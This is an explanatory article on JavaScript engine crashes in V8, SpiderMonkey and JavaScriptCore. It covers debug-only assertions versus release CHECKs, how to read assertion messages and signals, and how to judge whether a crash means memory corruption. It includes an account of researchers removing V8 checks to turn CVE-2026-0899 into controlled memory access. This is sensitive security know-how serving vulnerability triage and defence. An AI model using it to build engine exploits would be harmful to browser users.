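# Debug-build assertion failures and release-build memory corruption in JavaScript engine crashes

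## JavaScript engines, their builds and the ways they crash

A JavaScript engine is the program inside a web browser that runs the scripts on a page. Chrome uses Google's V8, Firefox uses Mozilla's SpiderMonkey and Safari uses Apple's JavaScriptCore. All three are large C++ programs that occasionally crash on scripts that should run normally or end in an ordinary error message. Some of these crashes come from vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit, but many do not, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the crash message alone.

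An old SpiderMonkey bug, long since fixed, is a simple case. Around 2008 jruderman, in *Assertion failure*, reported this script:

```js
/a/.__proto__.__proto__ = { "2": 3 };
var b = /b/;
b["2"];
b["2"];
```

The first line gives every regular expression an inherited property named "2", and the last two lines read it. This is odd but legal JavaScript. In a debug build, which contains extra checks for the developers, SpiderMonkey stopped and printed "Assertion failure" with the condition that had turned out false. jruderman wrote that in an optimised build, which lacks those checks, "nothing bad seems to happen". The developer who took the bug agreed that nothing went wrong in release builds, called the failure "only a bogus assertion", lowered the bug's severity and corrected the check.

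In late 2025, gkw's *Assertion failure* reported another four-line SpiderMonkey script that produced a message of the same form. This time the engine developer Iain Ireland judged the bug "probably exploitable". SpiderMonkey's compiler could skip a check on an array index because the same check had succeeded earlier, even though a call in between could shrink the array and leave the second access out of bounds. Ireland thought sec-high, a label for serious vulnerabilities, was a reasonable rating. Mozilla fixed the bug in Firefox 147 before the faulty code reached a stable version.

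Ireland also remarked that the assertion is a general one that catches a variety of problems, and that it was probably too strict in another bug. The same message can therefore result from a false alarm or a serious vulnerability. For each crash, someone has to determine whether the failed check in a developer's build indicates a problem for people who run the shipped browser.

### The parts of an engine, and why attackers study them

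The parser turns a script's text into a tree, from which the engine produces bytecode, a list of simple instructions. The interpreter executes these instructions one by one. It can start immediately but runs slowly, so a just-in-time (JIT) compiler produces machine code for frequently run code while the script runs. The garbage collector reclaims the memory of objects that the script can no longer reach.

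V8 has several compilers on top of its interpreter. In *DUMPLING*, Wachter, Gremminger and colleagues describe Sparkplug, which translates each bytecode instruction without optimising it, and Maglev and TurboFan, which optimise based on the values a function has handled so far. If a function has added only small integers, the compiler can emit machine code for that case alone, with a guard that returns execution to the slower code when another kind of value appears. The result is safe only if the compiler is right about which guards and bounds checks it can omit. Wachter and colleagues cite a real V8 bug in which the compiler treated a value as 0.0 where it could also have been −0.0, an error that an attacker could ultimately use to run arbitrary code in the Chrome process that displays web pages.

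JavaScript engines attract attackers because they run code from untrusted sources. Any web page, or any advertisement on it, can supply a script, and the engine's C++ code does not automatically check that an array index is in bounds or that an object still exists. *When Flaws Cascade* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 2016 spyware attack on the activist Ahmed Mansoor, which used a vulnerability in Safari's engine.

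Three kinds of error make up most of what engineers call memory corruption:

- An out-of-bounds access is a read or write before the start or past the end of an object.
- A use-after-free is an access to an object after the program has released its memory, which may by then hold something else.
- Type confusion occurs when code handles an object of one type as though it were another, and so may take a number for an address.

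Ma and colleagues collected 241 high-impact vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2024 in four engines (the three above and Microsoft's ChakraCore). They counted 67 cases of type confusion, 49 of out-of-bounds access and 25 of use-after-free. Another 66 produced wrong behaviour without a crash.

### Debug builds and release builds

An invariant is a condition that programmers expect always to hold at a given point in the code, such as a list not being empty or a pointer not being null. An assertion is a line of code that tests an invariant and stops the program if the invariant is false. Debug-only assertions (DCHECK in V8, MOZ_ASSERT in SpiderMonkey, ASSERT in JavaScriptCore) exist in debug and developer builds but not in the browser that users install. Each engine also has checks that remain in the shipped program (CHECK, MOZ_RELEASE_ASSERT and RELEASE_ASSERT, respectively), and a failure of one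 of these causes a deliberate abort.

A build is one compiled version of the source code. When discussing crashes, a debug build means any build with debug-only assertions enabled, whether or not it is optimised. A release build is configured like the shipped program and lacks those assertions.

Developers' names for builds do not always match this distinction. In *What's Up With DCHECKs* (Sharon and Peter, 2022), a conversation between two Chrome engineers, Peter recalls that full debug builds of Chrome had become so slow that people worked in release builds instead and lost the assertions. Around 2021, Chrome therefore turned DCHECKs on by default in all non-official builds, including those developers call release builds. A V8 fuzzing report on Chromium's tracker lists both `is_debug = false` and `dcheck_always_on = true`. JavaScriptCore's developers have their own name for this mixture,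 "Release+Assert", which appears in a comment on WebKit's tracker.

A build named "Release" can still have assertions on, so the name alone can mislead someone reading a crash report. In April 2026, 2576361468 (2026), in *[JSC] ASSERTION FAILED* described a script that should have printed a TypeError and exited, but instead failed an assertion and stopped with exit code 132. The build's configuration was named Release but had assertions on. The reporter argued from the source code that a true release build would be unaffected. That may well be right, but every run in the report used the build with assertions. One WebKit developer could not reproduce the failure, and another, Dan Hecht, rejected the reporter's explanation of its cause before fixing it.

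A tester also cannot simply turn the assertions off for a second run. When A. S. (2020), in *Disable DCHECK*, asked for a flag to do this in V8's shell, Caitlin Potter answered that whether assertions are on is mostly decided when the program is compiled.

A failed assertion means that the program's state differs from what its programmers expected, and the expectation can be wrong. Chromium's *[heap-profiler] remove bogus DCHECK* deletes a check on a field that, according to the commit message, could legitimately hold any kind of value. WebKit also removed a mistaken check after Hecht (2026), in *[JSC] Remove an incorrect assert from greedy allocator stack coalescing*. A failure can also be harmless when the expectation is correct. In *DFG ASSERTION FAILED*, anbu1024 (2025) feared memory corruption in JavaScriptCore, but the maintainer Yusuke Suzuki replied that the compiler had been generating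 an exit for a path that no run of the program could take.

Other broken expectations are dangerous, and AI tools have recently been good at finding them. In April 2026, petermcneeley (2026) reported in *Checking asserts* an influx of security bugs in Dawn, Chrome's library for the WebGPU graphics interface, and attributed it to a jump in AI-assisted discovery. Dawn is not a JavaScript engine, but many of these bugs arose in a familiar way, when a script or another bug violated an assumption in the code. The Dawn team responded by enabling all its checks for supposedly unreachable code in release builds too.

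### Engine shells, fuzzers and sanitizers

Developers usually test an engine in an engine shell, a command-line program that contains the engine and little else, rather than in a whole browser. The shell is `d8` for V8, `js` for SpiderMonkey and `jsc` for JavaScriptCore. The shells also offer testing functions that web pages cannot call. For example, SpiderMonkey's `gczeal` makes the garbage collector run at unusual moments.

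Because of these differences, a crash in the shell may not occur in the browser. When a 2025 crash on Mozilla's tracker was traced to shell-only code, a developer proposed rating it low severity. But a script that uses shell functions can still expose a vulnerability. The script in a later report by gkw, *Assertion failure*, calls `gczeal` and other functions that are unavailable to web pages, yet the underlying bug was listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-4701.

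Most of the scripts in these reports come from fuzzers. A fuzzer here is a program that generates many JavaScript programs, runs each one and keeps those that make something go wrong. However, a bug in an engine often gives no sign that a fuzzer can detect. Wachter and colleagues point out that classical fuzzers notice a bug only when the engine crashes or an assertion fails. If a compiler bug produces a slightly wrong number, the script may have to perform several more steps before anything visible happens, and a random script is unlikely to contain them.

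People who fuzz engines prefer debug builds because an assertion can fail as soon as the wrong state arises, at a known line of code, whereas a release build may run to the end or crash much later in an unrelated function. In *Debugging mksnapshot bus error* (Manuel, 2024), a thread on V8's mailing list, Ben Noordhuis advised trying a debug build because its extra checks often catch bugs that appear as plain crashes in release builds. Assertion failures are also found without fuzzers. In *Assertion failure*, tsmith describes finding one in February 2026 by visiting a live website with a debug build of Firefox.

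Testers often add a sanitizer, which is compiler instrumentation that detects certain errors at run time. AddressSanitizer (ASan) reports invalid memory accesses when they occur. It can instrument the engine's C++ code, but not handwritten assembly or the machine code that the JIT compiler generates during a run. Assertions cover part of this gap, but developers must insert them by hand, and each can test only what is known at that point in the code.

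A good fuzzing report lets others reproduce the crash. gkw's October 2025 report in *Assertion failure* contains a five-line script, the shell flags, the exact build line (with `--enable-debug`), a stack trace and the source code change that probably introduced the fault. Mozilla restricted access to the report as a possible security bug, then lifted the restriction and declined to pay a bounty.

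Among the vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues studied, 29 first appeared as failures of a developer's check, and 65.5% of these could become memory violations in release versions. The study included only bugs that were high severity or had a bounty, so the share is presumably much lower among all the failed assertions that a fuzzer finds.

### Three origins of a crash

In some crashes, the engine deliberately aborts at a point its developers chose, because an assertion has failed or memory has run out. When Hodovan (2014) filed a deliberate abort in JavaScriptCore's compiler as a security bug, the developer Filip Pizlo replied that it was not a security bug and that the filing was misleading.

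In other crashes, the operating system stops the program for trying to access memory it is not allowed to use. The attempt is often harmless. A null pointer, for example, points to address zero, where systems keep no usable memory, so the access fails without changing anything.

The remaining crashes happen after memory has already been corrupted. The faulty write may have succeeded unnoticed, and the program crashes only when it later uses the corrupted data. These crashes matter most for security because the corruption comes first and an attacker may be able to influence it. In a log, they can look the same as a harmless bad access.

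| Kind of crash | What stops the process | Does it happen in a release build? | What it looks like in a log | Usual security meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug-only assertion | The engine, when an invariant is false | No. The script runs on, with or without later trouble | "Debug check failed" (V8), "Assertion failure" (SpiderMonkey), "ASSERTION FAILED" (JavaScriptCore) | Unknown until someone examines the bug behind it |
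| Deliberate abort | The engine, through a check that ships to users | Yes | "Check failed" in V8; in release builds of the others often only a trap or abort signal | Usually no more than a lost page |
| Null dereference | The operating system, on an access at or near address zero | Yes | Segmentation fault or access violation at a very low address | Usually no more than a lost page |
| Stack exhaustion | The operating system, if recursion passes the engine's own limit unchecked | Yes, though perhaps at a different depth | Segmentation fault, with the same functions repeated down the stack trace | Usually no more than a lost page |
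| Out-of-memory | The engine, when it cannot obtain memory; sometimes the operating system | Yes | An "out of memory" message, or a kill signal | Usually no more than a lost page |
| Memory corruption | The operating system, a sanitizer, a later check, or nothing at all | Yes | An ASan report; without ASan often just a segmentation fault | A vulnerability until someone shows otherwise |

The log column needs some caution because an engine may stop itself by making a bad memory access on purpose. In a log on WebKit's tracker, a failed JavaScriptCore assertion on Windows ends with "Access violation writing location 0x00000000BBADBEEF". The address is a deliberate marker, spelled to be readable, though the line looks like a wild write to memory. In gkw's October report, the top line of the stack trace is a SpiderMonkey function for ending the process, with the address 0x0, which a reader could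 mistake for a null dereference. Other logs show a numbered signal. The saved crash record of katoshi1337 (2025) has "TERMSIG: 6", the abort signal, above the text of the assertion.

Release builds usually provide less information about a crash. Haddad (2018), in *Release JSC test failure*, could quote only "Segmentation fault" from the test run. Red Hat's *[abrt] firefox* reports a Firefox 142 crash with the same signal and asks whether it meant a memory leak. The signal indicates an invalid memory access, not a leak, and doesn't identify the cause.

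One bug can also produce several kinds of crash. The title of a 2018 SpiderMonkey report by decoder, in *Assertion failure*, lists two assertion messages and a plain crash. Another SpiderMonkey script, from gkw, in *Assertion failure*, runs under `oomTest`, a shell function that makes memory allocations fail on purpose. But the log contains an assertion message, so the crash would go in the first row of the table.

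A script can crash a JavaScript engine for one person and not for another. In November 2023 ahaji… (2023), in *d8*, ran a script that tries to add 900 million numbers to a set, and V8's shell stopped with "Debug check failed" and a breakpoint trap. A V8 developer ran the same script and got an ordinary RangeError because the set had reached its maximum size. The developer suspected that a test harness around the shell was responsible. The reporter replied that the plain command caused the crash on three versions of Ubuntu and one of CentOS, but that the script exited normally on another version of CentOS.

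## Assertions that exist only in debug builds

DCHECK is a macro, a piece of shorthand that the C++ preprocessor replaces with other text before compilation. What replaces it depends on the build. Take a line that requires an index to be smaller than a length:

```cpp
DCHECK(index < length_);
```

In a debug build of V8, this line tests the condition. If the condition is false, V8 calls a failure handler with the file name, line number and text of the condition. The default handler puts "Debug check failed:" in front of that text and passes it to a function that prints the message and aborts the process. Nothing after the failed line runs, so the debug build gives no direct evidence of what the engine would have done next.

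A release build omits the test, the message and the abort. Older V8 source code replaces the whole line with `((void) 0)`, a C++ expression that does nothing. In newer V8 source code, where *logging.h* is part of a garbage-collection library, the compiler still checks that the condition is valid C++, but the program never evaluates it.

Anything else that the expression would have done disappears as well. Michael Giuffrida, a Chromium developer, described this trap in a mailing-list thread started by He (2017), in *Why DCHECK() is preferred then CHECK()*, and admitted that he still sometimes fell into it:

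```cpp
DCHECK(obj->DoThingAndReturnIfSuccessful());
```

A DCHECK may call a function that does some work and returns true if the work succeeded. A debug build runs the function and checks its result, but a release build removes the call, so the work never happens. Testing only debug builds won't reveal this kind of bug, because the program behaves correctly in them. V8's older code has a separate macro, `DCHECK_RESULT`, that keeps the expression when the checks are off.

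According to a Chromium code review for V8, DCHECKs are active if the build defines `DEBUG` or `DCHECK_ALWAYS_ON`. An optimised build can include them by defining `DCHECK_ALWAYS_ON`.

### The equivalents in SpiderMonkey and JavaScriptCore

SpiderMonkey's MOZ_ASSERT works the same way. In Mozilla's source code, the debug version tests the condition and, if it is false, prints it with the file and line and stops the process. The non-debug version contains only the comment "nothing".

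On most systems other than Windows, the macro stops the process by writing the assertion's line number to address zero. This probably explains the address 0x0 in gkw's October report.

JavaScriptCore uses the macro `ASSERT`, defined in WebKit's *Assertions.h*. When assertions are enabled, a failed `ASSERT` reports the failure, prints a stack trace and crashes the program. In other builds, the macro expands to `((void)0)`, as in V8.

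The assertion failure message does not always show whether the failed check was debug-only. V8 uses different wording for DCHECK and CHECK, but SpiderMonkey prints "Assertion failure" for both MOZ_ASSERT and MOZ_RELEASE_ASSERT. In a JavaScriptCore build with assertions on, RELEASE_ASSERT becomes ASSERT, so both produce the same text. For SpiderMonkey and JavaScriptCore, a tester has to open the source file at the reported line to see which macro it uses.

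### Checks that run in some builds only

Some checks run in more builds than an ordinary debug-only assertion, or in fewer.

| Check | Project | Builds in which it runs |
|---|---|---|
| MOZ_DIAGNOSTIC_ASSERT | Firefox | Debug builds, Nightly and early beta versions |
| MOZ_ASSERT_DEBUG_OR_FUZZING | Firefox | Debug builds and builds made for fuzzing |
| ASSERT_WITH_SECURITY_IMPLICATION | WebKit | Builds with assertions on, and others that enable security assertions separately |
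| SECURITY_DCHECK | Blink, Chrome's page-rendering engine | Builds used for testing and fuzzing |
| SLOW_DCHECK | Older V8 | Builds compiled with slow checks, if a run-time flag is also on |

Mozilla intends MOZ_DIAGNOSTIC_ASSERT for conditions that are not security-sensitive and may fail so rarely that only real users will trigger them. If such a check starts failing, developers should promptly change it to a MOZ_ASSERT while they investigate, so that it stops crashing users' pages. A crash in Nightly, Firefox's daily test version, may therefore be impossible to reproduce in the released browser even though the bug is still there.

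Blink, Google's fork of WebKit, inherited the check. In *Update of wtf/Assertions.h, and ASSERT macros deprecation*, Tamura (2016) told Blink developers to replace ASSERT_WITH_SECURITY_IMPLICATION with SECURITY_DCHECK. Peter Kasting asked why the new macro should exist, since any assertion with security implications in Chromium code should, he wrote, be a CHECK. Elliott Sprehn replied that some of these assertions were too slow to ship. One of them would have added a function call to every type cast. Google's fuzzing system, ClusterFuzz, could still use them.

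Release builds may therefore omit a check because it would slow them down, and a debug-only assertion may guard against memory corruption. According to WebKit's comment on ASSERT_WITH_SECURITY_IMPLICATION, the assertion is meant to catch bugs such as bad casts, out-of-bounds accesses and use-after-frees, and developers should report its failures as security bugs.

WebKit's guide to its macros recommends the plain ASSERT for mistakes that would cause wrong results rather than a crash or memory corruption. A failed ASSERT can still be a memory-safety problem, because the programmer has to predict the consequences of a failure they believe cannot happen, and the code around the assertion may change later.

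In V8's 2012 source code, a build includes SLOW_DCHECK assertions only if it enables slow checks, and those assertions test their conditions only if the flag `enable_slow_asserts` is also on. Two debug builds of the same version can therefore behave differently on the same script.

All these macros check the engine's C++ code. An assertion inside a JIT compiler can test the compiler's own data while it generates machine code, but it can't test values when that machine code runs. For that, the compiler has to include checks in the code it generates. JavaScriptCore does this, and according to a comment in its assertion header, ordinary crashes use processor registers in the same order as "JSC's JIT asserts" so that crash-report tools can read both.

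### One failed assertion, three outcomes

The following function, invented for illustration, returns one element of an array:

```cpp
int Values::Get(size_t index) {
  DCHECK(index < length_);
  return data_[index];
}
```

Suppose the array has three elements, at indexes 0, 1 and 2, and a bug elsewhere in the engine leads to the call `Get(3)`. A debug build stops at the DCHECK and prints the condition. A release build doesn't include the DCHECK, and nothing else checks the index, so the function reads the memory just after the array and returns whatever number is there.

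This out-of-bounds read probably won't cause a crash, since the memory next to an array usually belongs to the same process. If the engine returns the number to the script, it leaks data from memory the script should not be able to read. A function that wrote to `data_[index]` would be worse, because it would overwrite the neighbouring data.

Now suppose that the programmer had added a second check:

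```cpp
int Values::Get(size_t index) {
  DCHECK(index < length_);
  if (index >= length_) return 0;
  return data_[index];
}
```

The debug build stops at the same place with the same message. In the release build, the `if` catches the index that is too large, and the function returns 0. The script may get a wrong answer, but the function does not access memory outside the array. If the second check were a CHECK, the process would end there instead.

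In a third version, the function handles arrays of zeros separately and does not need the index for them:

```cpp
int Values::Get(size_t index) {
  DCHECK(index < length_);
  if (all_zero_) return 0;
  return data_[index];
}
```

If the test case uses an array of zeros, the release build returns 0 and the bad index has no effect. But the same mistake with an ordinary array would reach the last line and read out of bounds, as in the first version. A clean run on a release build only shows what happened with one script, so someone still has to read the code to find out whether another script could cause harm.

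In a related case, a caller reads an element and ignores its value. An optimising compiler may remove the unused read, but if it doesn't, the read is still out of bounds.

In a debug build, all three versions produce the same log, except perhaps for the line number. The assertion message gives the condition that failed but not the code that follows it, which in these examples determines what happens in a release build.

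### What Chromium asks of its developers

Chromium's developers have changed their minds about how much a failed DCHECK matters. In the 2017 thread, a participant named He asked why the project preferred DCHECK to CHECK. Daniel Cheng answered that a CHECK takes time on every run, and that there is no point in spending that time testing something that is always true. Cheng added that Blink used CHECK in selected places where a crash was better than a possible security bug.

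Kasting put the principle more strongly, saying that programmers should write a DCHECK only for a condition they know will never fail, so "It's not a concern what happens if it fails, because it doesn't fail."

Later in the thread, Sky Malice described a problem with this. Malice had been changing CHECKs to DCHECKs after a CHECK caused unnecessary crashes in the stable version of Chrome. Some of the code searched a collection for an item, asserted that the search had found it, and then used the result. A failed search would give a result pointing past the end of the collection. A CHECK would stop the program at that point, but with a DCHECK the release build would go on to use memory that might belong to something else.

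Kasting advised using DCHECKs in such cases if the programmers knew that the conditions held. He would reserve CHECK for a few purposes, such as conditions whose violation would certainly open a security hole, partly because it is not always obvious what an attacker could exploit.

Kasting's argument depends on the claim that DCHECKs don't fail, and by 2021 it was clear that many did. In *PSA*, Drissman (2021) urged colleagues to run Chromium with DCHECKs on and reported hitting four failures the last time he did so. One was months old and well known. Other developers replied that they had switched the checks off because failures kept interrupting their work. Chris Lam wrote, "I like DCHECKs. I write DCHECKs. I never run with DCHECKs." Drissman called this a downward spiral, because developers who turned the checks off then added new failures without noticing.

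The same discussion includes a failure that was clearly harmless. Aleks Totic had written a DCHECK that a table's column widths must add up to the table's width. ClusterFuzz kept making it fail, often because rounding errors left a cell about 0.1 pixels too wide. Totic fixed every failure to keep the check, but thought it would have been fine if the bugs had never been found. Another developer, Wez, replied that the DCHECK itself was wrong and should have allowed for small differences. He still wanted every DCHECK failure to start as a P1 bug, the second-highest priority, even if it later proved benign.

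In March 2023, *Updated styleguide re. CHECK()s and friends* (Boström, 2023) announced that Chromium would prefer CHECK by default and keep DCHECK for conditions that were too slow to test in the shipped browser. DCHECK failures would also count as P1 bugs. Boström's reason was that when a release build continues past a violated condition, the effects are often severe and turn up as security bugs.

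The current guidance, Chromium's *CHECK(), DCHECK() and NOTREACHED()*, goes further and treats a failed invariant as undefined behaviour, the C++ term for a situation in which the language places no limits on what a program may do. It classes every such failure as a P1 bug, however rarely it occurs. In response to the old argument about overhead, it notes that, after a great deal of work, CHECK's crash instructions add almost none on modern processors. One of its examples of good code is almost the same as Malice's. The code searches for something, checks that the search found it, and then uses the result. The recommended check is now a CHECK, with a comment that a security bug would otherwise occur on the next line.

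DCHECKs run only in developers' builds, on test machines and for what Chromium calls a "minuscule" group of users, who do not represent all platforms. These users are a small part of the audience for Canary, Chrome's earliest public test version. In 2021, according to Wez, Google was sending Albatross, a build with DCHECKs, to a fraction of Canary users on Windows. Because so few people run the checks, a lack of crash reports from users is poor evidence that a DCHECK never fails.

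The P1 rule sets the priority for investigating a failure, but a P1 rating doesn't mean the failure is a proven vulnerability. Totic's rounding errors and an out-of-bounds index would both start at P1. The rule makes sense because a developer who sees only the failed condition cannot yet tell which of the two caused it.

The guidance also mentions the possibility that Chromium will change DCHECKs in release builds so that the compiler assumes each condition is true and optimises the program on that basis, using `__builtin_assume()`. In the second version of the accessor above, the compiler could then treat `index` as always smaller than `length_` and delete the `if` as unreachable, so the release build would read out of bounds after all.

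SpiderMonkey already uses a similar technique for code that its programmers believe the engine can never reach. Mozilla's macro MOZ_MAKE_COMPILER_ASSUME_IS_UNREACHABLE fails an assertion in a debug build and, in other builds, lets the compiler assume that execution never gets there. Mozilla discourages the macro in most of Firefox but accepts wider use in SpiderMonkey. The example in the source code converts a value that must be an integer or a floating-point number. If the value were of some third type, a debug build would stop, but a release build could do anything, including treating the value as one of the two expected types. When an assertion message points to a line with this macro, the release build may differ from the debug build by more than the missing check, because the compiler may have removed other code too.

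### Reading an assertion message

In August 2025, Dalsgarð (2025), in *Consistently hitting a failing DCHECK during garbage collection*, posted this failure from a program that used V8 outside a browser:

```text
# Debug check failed: 0 < delay_ms (0 vs. 0).
```

The line above it in the log gives the assertion's location, line 229 of `memory-reducer.cc`. "Debug check failed" means the assertion is a DCHECK. The condition that follows, that `delay_ms` is greater than zero, should have been true. The numbers in parentheses are the values on the two sides of the comparison, in order, so `delay_ms` was 0. V8 can print both values because the programmer used `DCHECK_LT`, a form of the macro for "less than" comparisons. SpiderMonkey's MOZ_ASSERT prints the text of the condition without the values.

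The stack trace shows how the program reached the assertion. Its top four lines come from the code that reports the failure and aborts, and are of little use. The fifth is `ScheduleTimer`, the function that contains the assertion, called with `delay_ms=0`. The lines below it show that V8 had just finished a garbage collection.

Dalsgarð saw no effect in production builds, where the DCHECK was off, but worried that something was violating an invariant. Omer Katz, a Chromium developer, looked at the current code and struggled to see how the failure could happen. The cause was a wrong time unit in Dalsgarð's own program. V8 gets the time in seconds from the program that embeds it, but this program had been supplying nanoseconds. Once Dalsgarð corrected the unit, the failure went away.

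The seriousness of the failure depends on what the condition protects. The memory reducer decides when V8 should run extra garbage collections to free memory, preferably while the program is idle. In an older copy of the code, V8's *memory reducer* (2015), the reducer picks a time for the next collection, either 500 or 8,000 milliseconds ahead, subtracts the current time and passes the result to `ScheduleTimer` as the delay. That function checks that the delay is positive, adds 100 milliseconds and sets a timer.

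Dalsgarð did not explain how a clock in the wrong unit led to a delay of exactly zero, but rounding is one possibility. V8 stores these times as floating-point numbers, which become less precise as they grow. If the clock counted nanoseconds from 1970, V8 would have treated the count as seconds and converted it to about 1.75 × 10²¹ milliseconds. Neighbouring floating-point numbers of that size are 262,144 apart, so adding 8,000 would leave the number unchanged and the difference would be zero. If the clock started when the computer did, the numbers would be smaller, and rounding could explain the zero delay only if the computer had been running for a long time.

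With a delay of zero, a release build would set the timer for 100 milliseconds. V8 might then wake up too often or collect garbage too early, which would waste processor time. The function uses the delay only to set the timer, not as an index, a size or an address. The code therefore supports the view that this failure at this line does not lead to memory corruption. It is better evidence than Dalsgarð's observation that nothing visible happened, because many out-of-bounds reads also have no visible effect.

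That judgement does not cover every effect of the faulty clock. V8 also uses the time to measure how fast a program allocates memory, and other parts of the engine may use it too. The copy of the code is older than the version Dalsgarð ran, although the function name, the condition and the call after a garbage collection all match the stack trace.

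## Deliberate aborts that remain in release builds

A failed CHECK stops every build, including the browser that users run. Here is the array function from the previous section with a CHECK in place of the DCHECK:

```cpp
int Values::Get(size_t index) {
  CHECK(index < length_);
  return data_[index];
}
```

If a bug elsewhere in the engine causes a call to `Get(3)` on an array of three elements, the process ends on the first line. The second line never runs, so the script doesn't receive a value from the memory after the array.

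A related macro, called NOTREACHED in Chromium and UNREACHABLE in V8, marks code that should never run, such as the end of a function whose switch statement already handles every case. It ends the process if execution does reach that code. Chromium's macro did not always do this. In *base::debug::BreakDebugger is bad, question mark?* (2018), Wez described a plan to make NOTREACHED crash immediately in release builds. Before that change, the shipped browser may have kept running after reaching a NOTREACHED.

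### How a failed check ends the process

When a CHECK fails, V8 prints a message, adds a stack trace if the surrounding program supplies a function to print one, and aborts. In official builds, the message is only "V8 CHECK or FATAL", without the condition that failed. V8's developers assume the stack trace is enough to debug the failure.

Chromium's code outside V8 aborts more abruptly. According to the comment in Chromium's *immediate crash* (2019), the purpose is to crash "in the fastest possible way with no attempt at logging". Each CHECK needs a trap instruction at its own address. Compilers tend to merge identical code, and if they merged the traps, the crash address would no longer show which check had failed.

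On x86 processors, the method executes `int3`, a breakpoint instruction, and then `ud2`, an instruction that the processor always rejects. `ud2` keeps the program from running past the failed check if `int3` doesn't stop it, as in theory it should. According to a comment in a later version, Chromium's *immediate crash*, developers had seen crashes that pointed to `ud2`. They suspected that a signal handler was catching the breakpoint and letting the program continue.

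MOZ_RELEASE_ASSERT ends the process the same way MOZ_ASSERT does in a debug build, on most systems by writing to address zero. JavaScriptCore's RELEASE_ASSERT executes a trap instruction.

The operating system does not know that the program stopped on purpose. It ends the process with a signal, as it would after any other crash, and the browser's crash reporter can send a report. On Linux, a command shell usually shows the signal as an exit code, which is 128 plus the signal's number:

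| Signal | Exit code | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| SIGILL | 132 | An instruction that the processor rejects, such as `ud2` |
| SIGTRAP | 133 | A breakpoint instruction, such as `int3` |
| SIGABRT | 134 | A call to the system's abort function |
| SIGSEGV | 139 | An invalid memory access, including the deliberate write to address zero |

The first three usually mean a deliberate abort. SIGILL can also occur when memory corruption makes the program jump to bytes that are not valid instructions. A tester can tell the two causes apart by looking at the instruction at the crash address and the function that contains it.

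### Why Chrome does not count an abort as a vulnerability

An exploit needs the program to keep running in its faulty state so that the attacker's script can receive a leaked value or the engine can use data the script has overwritten. An abort ends the process and the script with it, and the operating system reclaims the memory. Reloading the page only triggers the same abort.

Chromium's *Top security things for Chromies to remember* advises developers to "Intentionally crash" because crashing is better than being exploited. For the same reason, Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* classifies a way to hit a CHECK as a stability problem, not a vulnerability. Google wants to hear about such bugs but does not pay rewards for them. The rule also covers internal errors in Tint, Chrome's compiler for graphics programs called shaders. Tint deliberately ends the process when such an error occurs, so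 it produces no output that could do harm later.

A CHECK that a web page can trigger is still a bug. Chromium tells its developers not to use CHECK to validate data from websites. Ordinary code should test that data and reject it if it is invalid. In V8, a script that tries to make a set too large should get a RangeError, as ahaji…'s script did for the developer who ran it. If V8 aborted instead, users would lose the page because of a mistake in a script.

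Chrome also gets aborts from the C++ standard library. C++ does not require `std::vector` to check an index, but Chrome uses an implementation called libc++ with extra checks, known as hardening, that abort if the index is too large. The name `__libcpp_verbose_abort` in a stack trace is a sign of such an abort.

Chromium calls such an abort a "safe crash". If a test case reliably causes one in production builds, the bug counts as functional, even though the code tried to access an out-of-bounds element. The same code compiled with a different standard library may actually read out of bounds, and ASan may report that as memory corruption, but each result is correct for its own build.

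Hardening in libc++ protects only that library's containers. V8's C++ code uses some of them for internal data, but V8 itself manages the memory that holds a JavaScript array's elements. Machine code from the JIT compiler reads and writes those elements without going through libc++, so an index error in that code can still corrupt memory.

### CVE-2026-0899: three CHECKs after a lookup

In January 2026, Google announced CVE-2026-0899, a high-severity out-of-bounds memory access in V8. *CHECK Removed, Context Confused, Checkmate Achieved* explains the cause, which STAR Labs worked out from the published fix while the original report was still private.

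The bug concerned JavaScript classes. A class can contain fields, which V8 sets up for every new object, and static blocks, which run once when the script defines the class. V8 creates one hidden function for the fields and another for the static parts. It also numbers each function in the source and later uses that number to find the function's record.

When V8 has to recompile one of the hidden functions, as it sometimes does, it parses the whole class again and must assign the same numbers as before. If fields and static blocks alternated in the source, the parser could assign a hidden function's number at the wrong point, and V8 would look up the wrong record. With the fix, V8 stores whether fields or static parts came first. When it parses the class again, it reserves the earlier hidden function's number before continuing.

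In every build, V8 runs three CHECKs after the lookup. They compare the recorded function's start, end and number with those of the function V8 is compiling. In STAR Labs' test, the start positions were 1,419 and 1,700, so V8 stopped before it could use the record.

The researchers deleted these checks from their own copy of V8 to see what would happen. V8's developers had not removed them, despite the write-up's title. At first the script ended in a TypeError, which would look harmless in a log. With a different script, the modified engine corrupted memory, and the researchers eventually gained control over what it read and wrote. In an unmodified V8, the three CHECKs had caused an abort instead.

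It is less clear whether these checks protected users in every case. STAR Labs tried to bypass them but failed. Under Chrome's rule, STAR Labs' test case would show only a stability bug, yet Google had rated the bug high severity and described it as a memory access. The original test case, which STAR Labs had not seen, may have reached memory by another route. Google may also have based its rating on what the bug could do in principle.

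### When an abort does not settle the matter

A CHECK can fail after memory has already been damaged. In this invented function, which adds an element to an array, the check comes too late:

```cpp
void Values::Append(int value) {
  data_[length_] = value;
  length_++;
  CHECK(length_ <= capacity_);
}
```

If the array is already full, the first line writes past its end. The CHECK fails two lines later, so an attacker has almost no time to use the damage. But engines also have checks that run much later, for instance when the garbage collector finds an object with an invalid header, and the script may have run for a long time since the faulty write. A different script could use the damaged memory before the garbage collector reaches it, so the bug may be exploitable even though this test case always aborts.

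The check may also guard only one path. An engine might read array elements through a checked function, `Get`, in most places and through a faster, unchecked function where speed matters. A fuzzer that reaches the checked path will report a deliberate abort, but someone still has to search the code for callers of the faster function that could receive the same bad index.

Many other products include V8 or other parts of Chromium, but they may lack this protection because their makers may choose a different compiler, settings or standard library. Chromium warns that a bug it classes as functional can be a security bug in such a product, and leaves it to the product's makers to know what they are shipping. Google might not copy the fix for such a bug into Chrome's release branches or hide the report. Attackers can read public reports and fixes to look for security bugs in other products.

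Even in Chrome, not every CHECK is fatal. According to Debian's copy of Chromium's *check.h*, a programmer can add an argument such as `base::NotFatalUntil::M120`. Until version 120, a failed check then only sends a report, and the program continues. This lets developers find out whether a condition always holds before the check starts to crash users' pages. The Chromium project tells developers not to use the argument if a failure would lead straight to a memory bug.

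Debian's *check.cc* makes these checks crash immediately in non-official builds so that fuzzers and other tests detect failures early. A failed CHECK may therefore abort a tester's optimised build that has no debug-only assertions, while the browser that users have at the time keeps running. V8 has its own CHECK macro, so this applies mainly to crashes elsewhere in the browser.

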